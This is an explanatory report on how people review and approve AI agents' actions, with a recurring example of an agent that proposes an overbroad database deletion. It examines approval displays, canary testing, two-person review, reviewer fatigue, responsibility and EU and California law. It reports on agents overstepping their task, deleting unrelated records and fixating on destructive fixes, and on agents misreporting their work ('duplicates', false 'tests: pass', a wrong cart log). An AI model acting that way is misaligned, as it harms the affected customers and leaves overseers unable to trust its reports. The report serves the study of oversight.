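- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a minority of very active ones.
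- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from people, and took this as a sign of closer engagement.

Comments are a weak measure of attention, since a longer discussion may mean only that the code was confusing. Some comments also come from review bots, which wrote about half of them at the company that He and colleagues studied. None of these counts measures how many faults the reviewers missed.

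### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. After developers had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, their commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180 per cent. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50 per cent, and releases (packaged versions of software that users can install) by only 30 per cent. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

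The researchers attribute the gap between commits and releases to stages that still depend on people, including code review and launching a product. Their estimates fit a model in which more AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at those stages. But they can't say how much of the delay comes from review, and they measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

The gap may exist because reviewers are rejecting faulty code, because sound changes are waiting in a queue, or because many of the extra commits were too minor to justify a release. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the extra pull requests merged at nearly the usual rate, so the shortage of reviewers led mainly to less thorough review, not to less code being merged.

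## Making human review more accurate

The reviewer at the online shop should refuse the agent's deletion command, because it matches on surname alone and would remove unrelated customers' addresses. Their decision depends first on whether the request shows them this.

### What the reviewer needs

An approval prompt for the deletion might look like this:

```
Allow this command?
psql "$PROD_URL" -f /tmp/cleanup.sql
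[Yes]   [Yes, and don't ask again]   [No]
```

Like `npm test`, this command runs a file whose contents the prompt doesn't show. A usable request for the same action would look more like this:

```
DELETE 40 ADDRESSES FROM THE LIVE CUSTOMER DATABASE

Effect (from a trial run)   28 rows are exact copies of an address that stays
                            12 rows are the only address on file for a customer
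How the command picks rows  Same surname
Task the user set           "Find the fault, fix it and clean up the records"
Agent's stated reason       "These rows are duplicates"
Undo                        From a saved copy, by a database administrator only

[Approve these 40 rows]   [Change the command]   [Refuse]   [Ask the agent]
If nobody answers by 10:30, the deletion will not run.
```

The line about the 12 rows gives even a reviewer who can't read database commands a reason to refuse. It also contradicts the agent's stated reason, so the request should show both and label the one that came from the agent. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed an agent's log that recorded three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. The gate should therefore work out the effect itself. If it can't, it should display "effect unknown" instead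 of the agent's description of it.

The reviewer also needs enough time to read all this, and a practical way to say no. Four of the 12 people in the same study wanted some option besides accepting or rejecting what the agent proposed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer not be someone who benefits from the approval, and that employers drop targets that reward volume. The developer at the shop wants the job finished, so whoever is responsible for the customer database would be a better judge of the deletion.

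### Clear information is not enough

The prompts in Yan's experiment stated in plain words the data, recipient or amount involved, but people who decided on every action still approved 40 per cent of the overreach. Reviewers can compare an action with the task when the wording is clear, but they don't always do so.

How a display arranges the information may matter as well. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge an agent's finished answers with three kinds of summary:

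| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written account with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The ranking is tentative because each summary came with different tasks and each figure for wrong answers rests on about 23 judgements. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a reasonable process can still contain a wrong price or a bad match.

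The researchers built the new display described earlier around the list of requirements. It raised people's confidence but did not help them catch more errors, although those who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. One likely cause of the false confidence is that the display followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display put a green tick next to that requirement. The request for the shop's deletion would have the same flaw if its first line read "✓ Duplicates confirmed" based only on the agent's report.

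### Approving a plan instead of every step

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people contribute at this stage. In the study, 248 people used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings. One group could edit the plan, one could correct each step as the assistant carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither. The table gives the share of attempts that ended correctly.

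| | Neither | Edited the plan | Supervised the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan: one step combined two actions, and the assistant did only one | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Sound plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Sound plan, but the assistant often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan fixed a few attempts when the plan was flawed, but ruined more when it was sound. Supervising the steps helped with the itinerary task, where the mistake appeared only during execution, though more than three quarters of those attempts still failed. The groups' average results across all six tasks did not differ reliably.

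The participants seem to have trusted almost any plan, sound or flawed. Trust matched the plan's quality for 75 to 97 per cent of each group on the three tasks with sound plans, but for only 3 to 27 per cent on the three with flawed plans. Developers working on real projects may be choosier, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans.

Checking at a few points during a task is a compromise between checking every step and checking only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, once with a single check at the end and once with intermediate checks. A formula placed the intermediate checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work that followed. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of a 30-step task, it wastes 27 further steps when the check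 comes at the end, but only seven when the check comes after step 10. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

That is good evidence that a single final check is inefficient, but the evidence is about speed. A company also needs to know whether reviewers catch more of the dangerous actions.

Plan approval is most useful when it sets limits that the gate can enforce later. The developer could approve "delete duplicate addresses" on the condition that an exact copy of every deleted row remains. The gate could test this condition in the trial run, and 12 of the 40 rows would fail. Without such a condition, approving the plan should not count as approving the deletion.

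### Previews and staged changes

A trial run previews an action's effects without making them permanent. EffectMatch and Caper, both described earlier, do this for database changes and for shell commands. Software judged the results in their tests, so the tests don't show how well people use previews. The argument for giving people previews is that a preview shows the 12 rows, which can't be seen in the text of the shop's command.

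Staging goes further by first making the change in a reversible form. The shop could hide the 40 rows for a week before deleting them permanently. If the reviewer misses a quarter of bad deletions, and customers' complaints expose half of those within the week, the share of bad deletions that become permanent falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent, even though the reviewer is no more accurate.

Staging has drawbacks. The hidden rows still hold personal data, which is a problem if a customer has asked the shop to erase it. Every program that reads the table also has to ignore those rows. A reviewer who knows that a mistake is reversible may take less care. Staging also can't help with emails or bank payments.

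### Pauses and forced questions

An enforced pause gives reviewers time but doesn't make them use it, as with the ten-second delay discussed earlier. Designers have therefore tried adding questions that people must answer before they can continue. Researchers call these questions cognitive forcing functions.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people. They reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another worked out what would happen if a step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

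People who looked for assumptions judged the drafts most accurately, and those who answered the what-if questions did worst. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the people who answered no questions. The paper therefore has reliable evidence that the assumption questions it recommends work better than the what-if questions, but not that they work better than an ordinary review.

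A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw figures, and puts the odds of an accurate judgement at less than half as high with the assumption questions as with none. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. A complete reversal may mean that the analysis coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round. The assumption questions helped if it did and did harm if it didn't, so the experiment can't support either conclusion until someone checks the coding.

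Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but the group that answered them had the lowest raw accuracy. A company therefore shouldn't choose between such questions by asking reviewers which they like.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with a clearer result. People who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received explanations, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating. The participants were taking advice on single decisions, not supervising an agent.

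Asking reviewers to state their reasons takes time from other requests. If writing a reason adds 20 seconds to a two-minute review, a reviewer clears about 26 requests an hour instead of 30. Reviewers will probably also start pasting the same reason into routine requests. A question specific to the action, such as "Which customers will have no address after this?", is harder to answer without looking. It makes sense to save such questions for the few actions that nobody can undo.

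### A second reviewer, or a fresh one

In theory, requiring two approvals catches many more dangerous requests than requiring one. If each reviewer misses 25 per cent of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent, so the pair catches about 94 per cent.

Misses are rarely independent, because both people read the same request. Suppose 15 per cent of dangerous requests lack the information anyone would need to refuse them. A reviewer who catches 75 per cent overall is then catching 88 per cent of the rest. Two such people catch

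0.85 × (1 − 0.12²) ≈ 84 per cent

The second reviewer adds nine points instead of 19 and doubles the reviewing time. In this example, a single reviewer would do slightly better than the pair if the requests included the missing information and the reviewer still caught 88 per cent of what is detectable.

The second reviewer should also decide without seeing the first one's answer. If they see an approval, they may assume their colleague has checked. Because each action then needs two separate reviews, two-person approval suits actions that are rare and irreversible.

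Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long jobs, and rotation, either between tasks or between doing a task with AI and doing it without, but they did not test these measures. The choice between them depends on why reviewers get worse. A break should help someone who is tired. If reviewers get worse because they see near-identical requests all day, switching to a different kind of request may work better. Ancker and colleagues' study of doctors' reminders suggests this, because it found that repetition mattered but yearly workload did not. However, a reviewer who has just rotated in may not know what the agent did an hour ago, so the request should then include the relevant earlier steps.

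### Testing reviewers with planted requests

A company can test whether any of these measures work by putting requests it knows to be bad into the queue and counting how many the reviewer refuses. This is called seeded testing, and Mitchell and colleagues call the planted requests canaries. The gate must discard every canary, even if the reviewer approves it.

Suppose the shop plants 40 bad requests among 2,000 over several weeks, and its reviewers refuse 30 of them. The detection rate is 75 per cent, but 40 is a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. With *p* = 0.75, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is

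(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

= (0.798 ± 0.143)/1.096

which runs from 60 to 86 per cent. The reviewers might be missing one dangerous request in seven or two in five. In the report's first example, where 72 per cent of dangerous actions reached a reviewer, the whole gate would stop somewhere between 43 and 62 per cent of them.

If the reviewers refuse only 26 of the next 40, the rate has dropped from 75 to 65 per cent, but chance could easily explain the difference. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real drop of that size, the company would need about 330 planted requests in each period. Even if the reviewers refused all 40, their true miss rate could still be about 7 per cent. If eight people share the 40 requests, each sees five, which is far too few to judge anyone individually.

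At two minutes each, reviewing 40 planted requests takes 80 minutes out of about 67 hours of review, or 2 per cent of the reviewers' time. Reviewing 330 would take 11 hours. Somebody also has to write the planted requests, preferably modelling them on past incidents and near misses. A command to delete the whole database is easy to refuse, so a test made of such commands would make reviewers seem more accurate than they are. The company should also have someone recheck a sample of refused genuine requests, since a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones.

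The company should tell reviewers about the tests, because secret testing would damage trust when it came to light. Reviewers will behave differently once they know. Some of this change is welcome, because they have more reason to look carefully when one request in 50 is bad than when one in 1,000 is. But the measured detection rate then applies only while the tests continue. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted requests by their style, and score well while missing real bad ones. A drop in detection whenever the company introduces newly written test requests would be a sign of this.

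Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to rate performance. They suggest responding to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or retraining. Using the results this way also gives the most reliable data, because people whose jobs depend on their scores have a reason to game the test.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

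All these remedies depend on a reviewer who knows the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes that knowledge. Good oversight takes expertise, attention and an understanding of what the system is currently doing. People keep these abilities by practising them, and agents take over the work that provides the practice. People therefore get worse at overseeing agents the longer they do it, and they are least prepared for rare, unfamiliar failures, where human oversight matters most.

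Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argued that as an automated industrial system becomes more capable, its operators get less practice and are less aware of the situation, yet they must still take over when it fails. Later research described automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to AI, which arises because developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve any request that sounds confident and is easy to skim, and training treats those approvals as success, agents may produce more such requests, which would make careful review even rarer.

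Experiments with agents support the part about automation bias. The participants who trusted flawed plans, and those who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, behaved as that research would predict. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings concern people's behavior during a task and don't show that anyone's abilities had declined.

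The evidence for lost skill is more indirect. It comes largely from other kinds of automation, developers' reports that they feel distant from the code they review, and early research in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Weaker connectivity while a tool does part of the work does not necessarily mean that a person has lost an ability, and writing an essay is a different task from judging a deletion. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a hypothesis.

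Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points suggest why adaptation may be harder, but they don't establish that skills are declining. Better displays are not a complete solution, because someone who no longer understands the shop's database may not see why 12 rows without a copy are a problem.

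Their remedy is for reviewers to regularly do some of the underlying work without AI. This reduces output, so a company would want to test whether it helps. It could have half its reviewers spend a day each week on such work and, after a year, compare what share of planted requests each group catches, using several hundred requests per group instead of 40.

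## Who is responsible for an approved action

Suppose the reviewer at the online shop approves the deletion after all, and the shop loses its only address for 12 customers. The log contains the reviewer's name and the time of the approval. That doesn't settle who is to blame, because other people decided how much information the request would show, how many requests the reviewer would get in an hour and whether the agent should have access to the database.

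### Authority without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar base an argument about responsibility on their comparison of the rate of requests with the rate of review. They argue that someone is responsible for a decision only if they have both authority, the formal right to set it in motion, and capacity, the ability to understand it in the time available. Capacity requires attention and access to the actual code and records.

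A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision *D* when *D* has happened and nobody had both:

Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

No person or body *E* had both authority over *D* and the capacity for it. A reviewer at the shop who has 36 seconds per request has the authority to approve the deletion but not the capacity to understand it. The database administrator would see at once that matching on surname is wrong, but the deletion doesn't require the administrator's approval.

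Romanchuk and Bondar use a schematic example, not a real incident, to show what an investigator would find after such a decision. The reviewer approved a change because the automated checks had passed, but one check only looked for the words "tests: pass" in the agent's own report. The software that coordinates the agents had accepted the work as finished because the agent had written "COMPLETE", no tasks were open and the agent's claim hadn't changed when the software checked again. Every part worked as designed, but nobody had established that the code was right.

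They also distinguish this from complacency. A diligent reviewer with too little time has to rely on such signals, so telling reviewers to concentrate harder won't help.

The argument that nobody is responsible is convincing for a single deletion, but much less so for the decision about how to set up the system. Whoever chose to run 50 agents with one reviewer had the authority to do so, and could have worked out that the requests needed 3.3 reviewers. They didn't need to understand any particular deletion to understand that choice. The vacuum is therefore a reason to look higher up in the company for the person responsible.

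### The nearest person takes the blame

In practice, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

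One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame. A light in their control room showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but not that the valve had stuck open. An agent's statement that it is deleting "duplicates" can similarly mislead a reviewer.

A single deletion can create both a responsibility vacuum, which concerns who deserves blame, and a moral crumple zone, which concerns who receives it. This can happen if the reviewer had no chance to understand the deletion and the company disciplines them because their name is on the approval. IBM has warned that keeping humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

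Some reviewers deserve part of the blame, though. A reviewer had real control if the request showed the 12 rows, they had two minutes to decide, and refusing took one click. If the request showed only the name of a script and 35 other requests were waiting, whoever designed and staffed the gate is mainly at fault. To tell these cases apart afterwards, a company needs a record of what the reviewer saw and how long they had.

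### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its oversight duties on companies and public bodies, not on individual reviewers, and only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The rules would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not the shop's coding agent.

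Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
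- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

This list doesn't require a person to approve each action. For many systems, someone who monitors the work and can step in may be enough. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate.

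Article 14's provision on over-reliance is weak, because a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still approve a bad request. A written warning might satisfy the wording without changing anyone's decisions. Planted requests would test whether reviewers rely on the system too much, but the article doesn't mention them.

Article 14 also sets no maximum number of decisions per reviewer and no minimum time for each. The European Commission's *Article 26* doesn't set these limits either. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves the organisations free to arrange their own resources. Technical standards or the Commission's guidelines could be more specific. A regulator could still argue that someone with 36 seconds per decision lacks the necessary support. Article 26 also requires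 these organisations to keep the system's logs for at least six months, and logs that include review times would help a regulator make that case.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

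Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of an unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy an applicant-ranking system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying to it, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

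### California's rule on dismissal and discipline

California requires human involvement in a narrower set of decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the provisions quoted in National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". That person can use the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews.

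If the human reviewer can't corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The employee must also receive a written notice. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the notice must disclose that the employer relied on the system, confirm that a human corroborated the output and name someone to contact.

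This requires more than clicking "approve", because the reviewer has to find support for the decision. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 insurance denials in ten seconds. Someone who signed 50 dismissals that quickly could hardly claim to have found support for them.

But the reviewer may look for support in the same data that the software used. Suppose a faulty scanner makes a warehouse worker appear slow. A reviewer who checked the software's score only against the scanner's records would repeat the mistake, while talking to the worker's supervisor might expose it. An earlier version of the bill was stricter and required the human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The signed law also doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers may argue that the software was only one of several factors.

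### A person on every consequential action

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, presented it as a way to prevent abuses through human oversight (California State Senate, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). The strongest argument for extending human oversight to every consequential action is that a person can refuse for reasons that aren't in the software's data. Anyone harmed by the decision also has a person to question. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action stopped about 60 per cent of the assistant's overreach.

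The main objection is that people stop paying attention. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that when people repeatedly approve agents' actions, "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", as The Next Web reports. He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but gradually stops after weeks of false ones. Brandwine calls this normalisation of deviance. People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice.

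This is an engineer's judgement, not a measurement, and Amazon sells services for running agents. But it fits the evidence from doctors' medication alerts and from Anthropic's testers.

The objection is much weaker when approvals are rare. A manager who reviews two dismissals a month or an administrator who reviews one database deletion a week isn't in the nurse's position. Requiring a person to approve every consequential action can therefore work if the list of consequential actions stays short.

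### No more output than people can review

A company can also limit its agents' work to what its reviewers can handle. Of the options that Romanchuk and Bondar consider, only this one keeps each decision with a person who has time to understand it. That is the strongest argument for the limit, since an approval could then show that a person understood the action and decided to allow it. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the company would lose the benefit of running many agents at once.

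People may also avoid a slow gate. *Reimagine 2026*, a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, draws on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026), the report found that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. The interviews were about approving projects rather than single actions, but developers are similarly tempted to avoid gates, and many Claude Code users have already done so by turning off permission checks. A gateway that holds the credentials would make the gate harder to avoid, though people could still use a different agent.

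A cap also provides time without ensuring that anyone uses it, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

### A named owner for the system

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Automated controls handle most actions. They include fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent and narrower permissions for each task. The person who deployed an agent is responsible for what it does, including any outage caused by a script it writes and runs. The Next Web reports that every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on a person's behalf, not that the person acted.

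Other people at Amazon favour the same approach. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, argued in November 2026 that companies should engineer systems so that they control outcomes whatever is running inside. In Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*, he compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort behind the main brakes and steering. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, describes managers setting limits that agents can't breach. Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge* reports that he calls this keeping people "on the loop", although it is closer to what Darapaneni and colleagues call "over the loop".

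Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

The strongest argument for a named owner is that the owner makes only a few large decisions, such as which permissions an agent gets, which actions need a person's approval and what miss rate is acceptable in tests. The owner can have both the authority to make these decisions and the time to understand them, even if the agents take thousands of actions an hour. *Reimagine 2026* advises companies to begin with human approval, widen an agent's autonomy once it has proved reliable and keep the option of narrowing it again. The owner would then have some evidence for these decisions, provided that somebody had read the approval requests.

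The main objection is that the owner can become a moral crumple zone too. An employee who deploys an agent may not have chosen the model, written the controls or set the deadline. Brandwine himself describes agents that fixate on a destructive approach, such as deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it. Blaming the employee for the resulting outage would shield the agent's supplier and the managers who chose it from responsibility.

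An owner may also see only part of the system. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will have agents running across different clouds and suppliers, and that the industry hasn't fully solved how to govern them together. She also advises customers to seek independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent software and the security controls.

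Naming an owner is fair only if that person can refuse to launch an agent, stop it, reduce its permissions and get more reviewers. If no employee has those powers, the company as a whole should answer for the harm. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a version of this as one option, where automated systems have the authority to deploy changes and the organisation bears the liability. They concede that this gives up personal responsibility for individual decisions and that its legal framework is largely undeveloped.

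They present these options as a forced choice, but a company can use different ones for different actions. The shop could require its database administrator to approve every deletion from the production database, and cap deletions at the number the administrator has time to examine. It could leave tests and code edits to automated checks and make its head of engineering the owner of the whole system. If the administrator saw in a trial run that 12 customers would lose their only address and approved the deletion anyway, the administrator would bear much of the blame. If an old "always allow" rule let the deletion bypass the administrator, the head of engineering would be accountable for it.
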